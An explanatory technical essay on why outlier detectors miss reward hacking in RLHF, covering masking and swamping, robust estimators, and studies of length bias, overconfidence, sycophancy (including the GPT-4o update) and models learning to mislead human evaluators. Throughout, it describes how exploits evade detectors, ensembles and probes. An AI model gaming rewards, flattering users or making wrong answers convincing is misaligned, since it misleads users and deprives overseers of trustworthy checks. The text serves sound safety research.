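A spectral filter helps against a group of bad responses with a strong common direction. Suppose 10% of a reference sample with 128 features lies at the ordinary distance of 11.3 from the centre, all in the same direction. The estimated centre moves by 1.1 standard deviations, and the variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 12. Trimming the most distant responses, as Miao and colleagues do, wouldn't remove the group, because its members aren't unusually distant, but a spectral filter would find it easily. The filter might also remove a group of good responses with a common direction,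 such as correct answers in a rare language.

A smooth exploit is much harder to detect. If the agreeable 10% of SFT responses lie one standard deviation out in some direction, they move the centre by 0.1 and raise the variance from 1 to 1.09. At 10% contamination, a filter has to tolerate excess variance of roughly 0.2 or more, because an adversary's tampering can change the variance of clean data by that much. The filter would therefore keep these responses. This is the right decision for estimating the centre, since they hardly affect it, but the detector would still accept them as normal.

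## How outliers hide each other and make good responses look bad

Bad responses in a reference sample shift its centre and stretch its measured spread, which a Mahalanobis detector uses as its unit of distance. This leads to two kinds of error. In *masking*, outliers distort the estimate of "normal" so much that the detector doesn't flag them. In *swamping*, the detector flags good observations because that estimate is distorted or too narrow. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, write that many people find masking hard to believe because they expect outliers to stick out.

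### One outlier among ten

Suppose nine of ten reward scores are 0 and the tenth is a million. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. The mean here is 100,000 and the standard deviation is about 316,000. The tenth score is therefore only 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule doesn't flag it, and wouldn't flag it even if it were a billion.

In general, if one of $n$ values is $x$ and the rest are 0, the mean is $x/n$ and the sample standard deviation is $x/\sqrt n$. The outlier's z-score, its distance from the mean in standard deviations, is then

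$$z = \frac{x - x/n}{x/\sqrt n} = \frac{n-1}{\sqrt n}.$$

The largest possible z-score in a sample depends on the sample size $n$. It first exceeds 3 at $n=11$, so a three-sigma rule can never flag anything in a sample of ten.

Mahalanobis distances have the same ceiling. *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection* (Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani, 2011) traces the theory to a 1963 paper by Samuel Wilks. In a sample of $n$ responses with normally distributed features, each response's squared distance is $(n-1)^2/n$ times a random number between 0 and 1, so it can't exceed $(n-1)^2/n$ however many features there are. With 100 features, the 99% chi-squared threshold is 135.8, so a detector using it can't flag any member of its own reference sample if the sample has fewer than 138 responses.

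Leaving the suspect response out when computing the mean and spread solves the problem for a single outlier. With two outliers, each one still distorts the estimate used to judge the other. Wilks extended his test to pairs, but testing larger groups quickly becomes impractical because there are so many of them. A sample of 1,000 responses contains 499,500 pairs and about $2.6\times10^{23}$ groups of ten.

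### A cluster that hides itself

A larger sample removes the ceiling for a single outlier, but not for a group that makes up a fixed share of the data. Take clean responses that follow a standard normal distribution, and let a share $\varepsilon$ of the sample sit together at a point $x$, a distance $r$ from the clean centre. The mean of the whole sample is $\varepsilon x$, and its covariance is

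$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)I + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,xx^{\top}.$$

The first term is the spread of the clean responses. The second comes from the gap between the two groups, and it grows with the square of that gap. The cluster lies $(1-\varepsilon)x$ from the estimated centre, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$D^2 = (1-\varepsilon)^2\,x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,r^2}{1+\varepsilon r^2} \;<\; \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

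Once the cluster is far away, doubling its distance also nearly doubles the estimated standard deviation in that direction, so the ratio of distance to standard deviation hardly changes. Suppose the cluster makes up 5% of the sample. Its squared distance is 15.8 at $r=10$ and 18.96 at $r=100$, and it never reaches 19. With ten features, the 99% threshold is 23.2, so the detector misses the cluster at any distance. If the mean and covariance were estimated from the clean responses alone, the squared distances would be 100 and 10,000.

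This is the worst case for the detector because the members of the cluster are identical. If they vary as much as clean responses do, each one also differs from the centre in the other $p-1$ directions. This adds about $p-1$ to its squared distance, so the cluster has to be larger to escape detection.

| Features | Threshold for $D^2$ | Share at which a tight cluster escapes | Share at which half of a cluster with ordinary spread escapes |
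|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 | 23.2 | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 135.8 | 0.73% | 2.6% |
| 128 | 168.1 | 0.59% | 2.3% |

The figures assume a large sample and a very distant cluster. More features make masking easier because the threshold rises to allow for ordinary variation in every direction, while the limit on the cluster's distance stays the same.

The same cluster can also make clean responses look like outliers, which is called swamping. If the cluster makes up 10% of a sample with 100 features, its squared distance is at most 9, while clean responses average about 110. The cluster has no spread in the 99 directions other than the one separating it from the clean responses, so it shrinks the estimated variance in those directions by 10% and makes clean responses look more distant. The detector flags about 6% of the clean responses and none of the cluster.

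Hubert and colleagues describe a case from a Philips factory in the Netherlands, where engineers measured nine characteristics of 677 metal television parts from a new production line. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances showed only a few isolated outliers. Distances from a robust estimate showed that 75 consecutive parts, numbers 491 to 565, deviated strongly from the rest. These parts made up 11% of the sample, and the formula limits a tight cluster of that size to a squared distance of 8.0. Even if the cluster had ordinary spread, its average squared distance would be about 16, below the outlier threshold of 19.0.

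Masking also affects detectors that don't use Mahalanobis distance. *Outlier Detection with Cluster Catch Digraphs* (2024) tested several that group neighboring points. In three dimensions, the detection rate of one fell from 99.9% to 87.8% as outliers rose from 2% to 15% of the data. A variant that discards small clusters still detected 97.3%.

The most dangerous contamination of this kind for a reward model would be a stock phrase or template that produces nearly the same representation each time. It would be very easy to spot using a clean reference sample, but a few copies in the sample could hide it.

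### Testing outliers one at a time

An old approach to groups of outliers is to remove them one by one. Pearson and Chandra Sekar proposed the first such procedure in 1936, according to Schultze and Pawlitschko's *Identification of outliers in exponential samples with stepwise procedures*. An *inward* test checks the most extreme observation, removes it if it is flagged as an outlier, and repeats until an observation passes. If the other outliers mask the most extreme one, the procedure stops at once and misses them all.

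Schultze and Pawlitschko analyze this failure for lifetimes that follow an exponential distribution. A standard test divides the largest value by the mean. If $k$ of $N$ values are outliers at the same point, this ratio approaches $N/k$ as that point moves farther out. With 100 values and a 5% error rate, the ratio must exceed about 7.4 to flag an outlier, so 14 such outliers can go undetected. With 10,000 values the threshold is about 12.2, and outliers can go undetected if they make up 8.2% of the data. The share needed to defeat the test goes to zero as the sample grows. Dividing by the median instead of the mean raises this share to one half.

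An *outward* test starts by setting aside the $r$ most extreme values. It checks the least extreme of these against the remaining data and works outward until it finds an outlier, then counts every more extreme value as an outlier too. This largely avoids masking if $r$ is high enough, but the developer has to correct for running several tests. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) found that a simpler remedy, an inward test that leaves a fixed number of the largest values out of the denominator, was about as powerful as the outward test. In the paper's simulations, masking was worst when the outliers were clustered.

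Removing points one at a time can work well if each step measures the right quantity. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, looked for small groups of points whose removal would reverse a regression's conclusion. Methods that added up the effects of individual points could miss these groups. A simple algorithm that repeatedly removed the most influential point and refitted the regression passed every test.

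### Fitting the most compact half

The standard remedy for masking is to estimate what is normal from data that probably contains no outliers. *Unmasking multivariate outliers and leverage points* (Rousseeuw and van Zomeren, 1990) proposed replacing the ordinary mean and covariance in the Mahalanobis distance with robust estimates. The usual choice today is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Rousseeuw introduced in the 1980s.

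The determinant of a covariance matrix measures the volume the data fills. The MCD searches for the $h$ of $n$ observations whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. It uses their mean as the centre and their rescaled covariance as the spread. Including a distant cluster would greatly increase the volume, so the best subset leaves it out. Setting $h$ to slightly more than half the sample gives a breakdown point near 50%, and $h=0.75n$ gives 25%.

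Checking every subset is feasible only for tiny samples. The usual algorithm, FastMCD, starts with $p+1$ random observations and uses their mean and covariance to compute every observation's distance from that mean. It then keeps the $h$ nearest observations, recomputes the mean and covariance from them, and repeats. No step can increase the covariance determinant, but the search may end at a poor subset, so the algorithm tries many random starts.

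Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, show the benefit of the MCD with 13 chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. Ordinary distances flagged none of the wines, while MCD distances clearly separated seven. In the 2008 review, MCD distances also revealed a large, distant group that ordinary distances had missed among 132,402 objects from a sky survey. The distant group was mainly galaxies and the majority mainly stars, so a robust detector can flag a group that is unusual but genuine.

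Hubert and colleagues advise having more than five observations per feature for the MCD, or more than 640 responses for 128 features. Using only half the data also makes the estimates noisy. With ten features, the MCD's variance estimates are about 20% as efficient as ordinary ones, so they need roughly five times as many observations for the same precision. A final step raises the efficiency to 82% by adding back every observation within the 97.5% chi-squared threshold and recomputing the estimates.

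That step also readmits smooth exploits, whose distances are below the threshold by definition. The MCD might never have excluded them. *Initial Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (Li and Jin, 2026) studies the case where a small share $\varepsilon$ of the data is bad and lies at a single point. If a share $\eta$ of the clean data is closer to the centre than that point, the MCD can exclude the point only if it keeps no more than about $(1-\varepsilon)\eta$ of the sample. An exploit at the median distance has $\eta=0.5$, so the MCD would have to keep less than half the data, which its definition doesn't allow.

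### What robust distances achieve in a simulation

In *Identification of Multivariate Outliers*, Filzmoser (2005) tested MCD-based detectors on 1,000 simulated points with 30 features. A tenth of the points were outliers, shifted by 1.5 standard deviations on every feature, so their centre was 8.2 standard deviations from the centre of the good points. With a 97.5% chi-squared threshold, the robust distance flagged all the outliers and 4% of the good points. By the calculation above, ordinary Mahalanobis distance would have flagged only about 11% of the outliers.

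The threshold also matters. Another rule in the test, from Becker and Gather, sets it so high that a clean sample has a 95% chance of having no points flagged. The rule flagged none of the good points but missed 16% of the outliers.

Filzmoser then gave the good data heavier tails than a normal distribution, using 200 points with five features. The 97.5% threshold still caught every outlier but flagged 20% of the good points, instead of the nominal 2.5%. Real responses probably have heavy tails on some features, since a few prompts need very long or very unusual answers. A robust estimate makes this swamping more likely because it is fitted to the compact core of the data, so good points in the tail look like outliers.

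All the detectors failed when the share of outliers was high, even though the MCD's theoretical breakdown point is about 48% with 30 features. Filzmoser attributes this to the search algorithm. In an earlier test with the same sample size and even more distant outliers, the algorithm found the right subset only when outliers made up at most 24% of the data. At 24%, a random start of 31 points has about a one in 5,000 chance of containing no outliers. With 128 features and only 10% contamination, the chance is about one in 800,000. The search can sometimes recover from a contaminated start, but developers can't rely on the theoretical breakdown point in high dimensions.

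### Breakdown points for detectors

Davies and Gather's *The identification of multiple outliers* (1993) extends the breakdown point from estimates of centre and spread to the flags a detector raises. The *masking breakdown point* is the smallest share of outliers that can make a detector miss an arbitrarily extreme outlier. The *swamping breakdown point* is the smallest share that can make it treat an ordinary observation as an arbitrarily extreme outlier. Good detectors can reach one half on both.

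Becker and Gather (1999), in *The Masking Breakdown Point of Multivariate Outlier Identification Rules*, extended the masking breakdown point to data with several features and related it to the breakdown points of the estimates that a detector uses. Serfling (2008), in *Robust Nonparametric Multivariate Outlier Identification*, compared detectors by their masking breakdown points at a fixed false-positive rate. Fixing the rate makes the comparison fair, because a detector that flags everything never misses an outlier. Serfling and Wang (2014) developed general foundations for studying both how outliers hide each other and how they make good points look bad.

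*A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data* (2026) gives a newer guarantee in terms of counts. A sample of $n$ observations contains $q$ outliers, and an adversary replaces $g$ of the other observations. A detector that fits its estimates to $h$ of the $n$ observations still flags sufficiently distant outliers if $g+q<n-h$. With $n=1{,}000$ and $h=750$, there must be fewer than 250 outliers and replacements combined.

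All these guarantees are limited because they cover only "sufficiently distant" outliers. For example, a detector for one feature can use the median as its centre and the rescaled median distance from the median as its spread, which gives it a masking breakdown point of about one half. But if a fifth of the sample sits 3.8 standard deviations above the clean average, the centre moves by 0.32 standard deviations and the estimated spread grows by 38%. A 1% threshold that should be at 2.6 standard deviations then moves to about 3.9, so the detector misses the whole group. It would catch the group at five standard deviations, whereas a detector based on the ordinary mean and standard deviation would miss it at any distance. *The Largest Nonidentifiable Outlier* uses simulations to measure how far out an outlier can lie before robust detectors catch it. For reward hacking, this distance is more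 informative than the breakdown point because an exploit doesn't have to be extreme to be harmful.

### Keeping the reference sample frozen

The simplest way to prevent masking in RLHF is to collect the reference sample before reinforcement learning and never change it. The policy's later responses then have no effect on the estimated mean and covariance. If a response lies 20 standard deviations from the mean, its squared distance is 400, whether the policy gives it once or in every conversation. The InfoRM detector has this protection because it uses SFT responses as its reference.

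Freezing the reference sample doesn't help if the SFT model already uses the exploit. In a reference sample of 10,000 responses with 128 features, 60 nearly identical bad responses are enough to avoid detection at a 1% threshold. The policy could then give this response to every prompt without being flagged. Trimming by ordinary distance would again fail to remove the cluster, but the MCD could remove it if its search succeeded.

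Such contamination is plausible when developers fine-tune a model on an earlier chatbot's output, as Miao and colleagues did with ShareGPT. If training taught the earlier chatbot to flatter users or pad its answers, the new model may learn these habits before its own reinforcement learning begins.

### False alarms on better answers

When the reference is frozen, a policy can set off alarms just by getting better, because the estimate of "normal" describes the older, weaker model. These alarms are a form of swamping. Suppose training teaches the policy to explain its reasoning more fully, which moves its good responses away from the SFT average in one direction.

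The cost depends on *precision*, the share of alarms that are real. If a share $q$ of responses are exploits, the detection rate is $d$, and the detector flags a share $f$ of the other responses, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{q\,d}{q\,d+(1-q)\,f}.$$

Suppose 200 of 10,000 responses are exploits and a ten-feature detector catches 180 of them. Its threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate on the SFT model's responses. The table shows what happens as the good responses move away from the SFT average while the exploits stay equally easy to catch.

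| Shift of good responses | Good responses flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 98 | 65% |
| 1 standard deviation | 2.0% | 196 | 48% |
| 2 standard deviations | 7.7% | 755 | 19% |
| 3 standard deviations | 26% | 2,548 | 7% |

After a shift of three standard deviations, reviewers have to read about 15 flagged responses to find one exploit. If developers train the policy to avoid alarms, the training will mostly penalize good answers.

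Trimming the reference sample also makes the detector flag more normal responses. With one normally distributed feature, discarding the most extreme 10% of the sample shrinks its standard deviation to 0.79 of the original. A threshold meant to flag 1% of normal responses then flags 4.2%. With 128 features, the rate rises only to about 1.8%. Statisticians correct for this by rescaling the covariance, as the MCD does, but the usual correction is exact only for normal data.

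Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases masking. Cerioli and colleagues argue that testing thousands of observations separately produces too many false signals to be practical in work such as fraud detection, where people have to investigate each one. They propose controlling the chance of any false alarm in the whole sample instead. For 10,000 responses and ten features, limiting that chance to 5% means raising the squared threshold from 23.2 to about 43. But if the reference sample is contaminated, a tight cluster then has to make up only 2.3% of the sample to escape detection, down from 4.1%.

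*Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for regression data that takes this trade-off into account. The method measures how much each point changes the results in many random subsets of the data. A detector that uses the largest of these changes is good at finding masked points but prone to swamping, while one that uses the smallest is less prone to swamping but worse at finding masked points. The method combines the two to find a clean subset, then tests every other point against it. In one of the paper's simulations, an older method that left out one point at a time flagged nearly all the good points.

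### Drift in a refreshed reference sample

Updating the reference sample as the policy changes can reduce false alarms on better answers, but it can also make the detector miss exploits. Both kinds of response become part of what the detector treats as normal, so it stops flagging them.

If developers add recent responses to the reference sample without checking them, copies of a new exploit can mask each other. Suppose they add 1,000 policy responses to a sample of 10,000, and half of the new ones are near-copies of the same exploit. These copies make up 4.5% of the enlarged sample, which limits their squared distance to 21. With ten features the threshold is 23.2, so the detector misses them however strange they are.

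Adding only responses that pass the detector to the reference sample prevents such a sudden change but allows a gradual one. Suppose response length grows by 0.3 standard deviations in each round of training, after which developers replace the reference sample with the policy's latest accepted responses. Each shift raises the share of flagged responses from 1% to only 1.3%, even if the detector measures nothing but length. Leaving the flagged responses out of the next sample hardly slows the drift. After ten rounds, the policy's average response is three standard deviations longer than the SFT model's. A detector using the original reference sample would flag 66% of the policy's responses, but one using the latest sample still flags very few.

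A KL penalty has the same weakness if developers measure it from the previous round's policy. The KL divergences of the ten small shifts then total only 0.45 nats, compared with 4.5 nats for the same overall shift measured from the SFT model.

Developers can catch this drift by keeping the original sample and comparing new responses with it as well, but that comparison also flags better answers again. If the original detector flags responses that the updated one does not, the policy has changed gradually, and someone still has to read the responses to find out whether they got better.

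## Exploits that look like quality: length, agreement and persuasion

The padded and agreeable responses in the calculations so far were made-up examples, but researchers keep finding that real language models exploit rewards with longer answers, tidier formatting, more confidence and more agreement with the user. Models do all of these things before reinforcement learning starts, and people often like them. The limits of outlier detection wouldn't matter much if real reward hacking consisted mostly of gibberish.

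### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF comes from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO in three settings: open questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversation (RLCD). They then grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward of SFT and PPO responses within each group. If training had improved anything besides length, responses of the same length should have scored higher afterwards. On WebGPT, only 2.0% of the total reward gain remained after controlling for length. The figure was 27.2% for conversation and 53.4% for technical questions, where the SFT responses were already near the length limit.

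The 2.0% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the average WebGPT response grew from 100 to 230 tokens, leaving few responses of similar length to compare before and after training. Any detector that measured length would flag a shift that large, so it isn't a smooth exploit. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a KL penalty three times as strong. Responses then grew by only a fifth, to an average of 120 tokens, and length still explained all but 15.1% of the gain.

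They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, responses grew to 118 tokens, and simulated judges (language models standing in for people) preferred them to the SFT model's responses 56% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO with the real reward model. The judges may be biased toward longer responses, but training on length must also have changed the responses in other ways, because picking the longest of eight SFT responses gave 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons.

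The reward models seem to have learned little from the WebGPT data besides a preference for longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the public rankings. For each of many school mathematics problems, it compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, a concise one of about 171 words and a padded one of about 477. An unbiased model would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often at either length. The oldest model did so far more often when the correct answer was padded. Several of the newer ones did so more often when it was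 concise, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language-model judges mildly preferred verbosity, choosing the wordier response 60.1% of the time. They chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time. Length bias has therefore become weaker and less predictable since 2023, but this doesn't make detection easier, because a short wrong answer is even less conspicuous than a long one.

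### Confidence in place of length

The obvious remedy for length bias is to subtract reward for each token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution*, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with one of the reward models from the previous study. As they raised the penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

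Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that hedging uses extra tokens and reward models already score it lower. Fein and colleagues had found that opening a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty lowered reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and that all five models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated without hedging. Some of the lost accuracy may come from shorter responses leaving less room to work out the answer, rather than from overconfidence.

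A detector would have had little signal to use here. Fifteen percent of answers went from right to wrong, while the typical response became slightly more confident and slightly shorter, which someone monitoring for excess length would have seen as an improvement.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the true reward of every test response is known. The outcome depends on which responses the optimized policy produces. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported information about those responses to determine which had happened.

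### Eloquence and formatting

Length and confidence are easy to think of in advance. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used regression to search more broadly for what a reward model pays for. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the ones the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were features a reward model might pick up by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted

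$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon,$$

where $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ absorbs differences between prompts. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the number of points that go with a feature when the others stay the same.

In an open reward model from OpenAssistant, the coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 before training on this dataset to 2.09 afterwards. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, still more than a third of the coefficient for harmlessness. The trained model disagreed with the human choice on 26% of pairs, though some of those human choices look doubtful. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both times.

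A coefficient of 0.81 is enough to change a policy greatly. Suppose 30% of an SFT model's responses are eloquent and differ from the others in reward only by the bonus. With $\beta=0.5$ in the KL penalty, training multiplies the odds of an eloquent response by $e^{0.81/0.5}\approx 5.1$, which raises their share to 68% with a KL divergence of 0.31 nats from the SFT model. By the limit derived earlier, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can flag at most about 3% of the eloquent responses. The regression only measures association, so part of the 0.81 may reflect real merits that GPT-4 Turbo's labels don't capture. The bonus would then be partly deserved, and the detector would be no better at separating the deserved part from the rest.

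Formatting follows the same pattern. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, and 39% of preferred answers contained a list, against 32% of rejected ones, so neither group would look unusual.

Very little data can turn a mild preference like this into a strong one. Zhang and colleagues removed every response containing a list from a training set, then added comparisons, making up 0.7% of the set, in which the version with a list always won. The resulting reward model preferred the list in 77.5% of otherwise identical pairs, up from 51%. Policies trained on such reward models used more lists and bold type than their starting model, which already used plenty of both.

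### Agreement with the user

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a suggested answer from the user. The five reward models favored the suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time when it was wrong, and between 60% and 99.6% of the time when it was right. Sycophancy is a hard problem because users are often right, and agreeing with them is then often part of a good answer.

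Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias toward sycophancy by finding and deleting the direction in a reward model's internal representation that corresponds to agreement. The technique had worked for length and hedging, but here it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. An outlier detector built on the same representation would probably also have trouble separating sycophancy from correct agreement.

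The best-known case of sycophancy is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard evaluations generally looked good, and that a small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but their concern was mostly about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test required for launch measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update.

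OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25. By April 27 the model's sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when metrics look good, planned an opt-in trial phase, and gave more weight to testers' impressions.

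OpenAI doesn't mention using an outlier detector, so the incident wasn't a direct test of one. It does show that a sycophantic model can pass checks based on scores and user approval. The people who sensed something wrong had spent a lot of time talking to the model, and they noticed a change in its general manner.

Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a detector tuned to a more familiar exploit, excess length, might have flagged the others instead.

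### Answers that persuade the people checking them

When a detector flags a response, someone still has to decide whether it is bad. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training a model with RLHF can make people worse at judging its responses.

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, a coding model of similar size wrote Python programs for algorithmic problems. The true reward is known for both tasks: whether the answer is correct, and whether the program passes all of the benchmark's tests. For training, they used substitutes that are easier to obtain. For questions, they tried a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general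 preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which imitates how people check code when they are short of time.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after training. Each task used 250 problems.

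| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so it isolates how convincing the mistakes were. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds on average against 540, so they weren't putting in less effort.

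Before training, the model's wrong responses were often easy to spot. It would argue for answer A and then switch to B, or quote something irrelevant, and its programs would crash on obvious edge cases. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was plausible. One incorrect program passed all four tests that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. Training had removed some of the oddities that an outlier detector needs. However, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so a detector that measured code structure might have flagged some of them.

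As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on the true reward. Correctness rose, and the models misled evaluators much less often than those trained on the substitute rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior.

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Researchers at Anthropic had built the original probe to catch a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately fine-tuned to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They recorded the model's activations on two short texts, one in which an AI says it is helpful and one in which it says it isn't, and measured where new responses fell along the difference. The probe caught the sleeper agent's bad code with an AUROC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues strengthened the method and reported the best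 result over many settings, but on their own model it did little better than chance. The probe may have failed because a model that has only learned what evaluators approve of lacks the internal representation of misbehavior that a model taught to misbehave on cue has. The result shows that success against deliberately trained deception is weak evidence of success against exploits that emerge during training, though it doesn't prove that an outlier detector would fail, since the probe isn't one.

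*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, seriously challenges these results. They reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made reward hacking far more likely than in normal RLHF. The reward models never saw the passage that a question was about, so they couldn't reward correctness. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, which was too little to determine the answer in more than 86% of cases. They re-ran one setting, which used a general reward model, with the full passage, a newer Llama model and smaller changes to the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the hacking didn't come back.

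Wen's team replied that they withheld the passage deliberately, because rushed human judges can't check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, the setting with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short. Because of their criticism, the original numbers are a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers. The criticism does less to weaken the narrower finding that matters most for detection, which is that a policy can learn to be convincing instead of correct when the reward can't measure correctness.

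The re-analysis also revealed a previously unnoticed pattern in the original setup. The trained models picked the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. A response that argues for B is normal, so no detector that checks one response at a time would flag it. Comparison with the starting model might not have helped much either, because that model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

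### When reward models disagree

Another way to find suspicious responses is to score each one with several reward models and look for disagreement. Coste and colleagues explored this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), as did Eisenstein and colleagues in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). The reward models in an ensemble learn from the same kind of comparisons but differ in random seed or in which part of the data they see. The outlier score is the standard deviation of their rewards,

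$$U(x,y) = \mathrm{SD}\big(r_1(x,y),\dots,r_K(x,y)\big).$$

The models agree on familiar responses because the training data constrain their scores, but they extrapolate differently to unfamiliar ones. Training a policy on the average reward minus a multiple of $U$ discourages it from producing responses that the models score differently. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that such ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it.

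A small calculation shows why. Suppose reward model $k$ gives a response the score $r_k = q + b + e_k$, where $q$ is the true quality, $b$ is a bias that all the models share, and $e_k$ is independent noise with standard deviation $s$. The bias is the same in every score, so it cancels out of every difference between them, and $U$ estimates $s$ alone. The mean squared error of the average score is

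$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{K}.$$

Adding models shrinks the second term and leaves the first untouched. Take three responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Quality $q$ | Shared bias $b$ | Noise $s$ | Expected score | Score minus $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gibberish | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −5.0 |

The ensemble catches most gibberish. A single reward model would score it above the honest answer 16% of the time, but the average of five does so only 1.4% of the time, and the models disagree six times as much about gibberish as about the other responses. With flattery, the ensemble is wrong more often than a single model. A single model scores the flattering answer above the honest one only 76% of the time, because noise sometimes favors the honest one. Averaging reduces this noise, so the average of five scores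 the flattering answer higher 94% of the time, and a larger ensemble would do so almost always. Subtracting the disagreement between models doesn't help, since it is the same for both answers.

Using reward models from different developers helps only if their biases differ. In an ensemble of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, the models would disagree about padding, which some reward and others penalize, but would largely agree in scoring a confident wrong answer above a hedged one.

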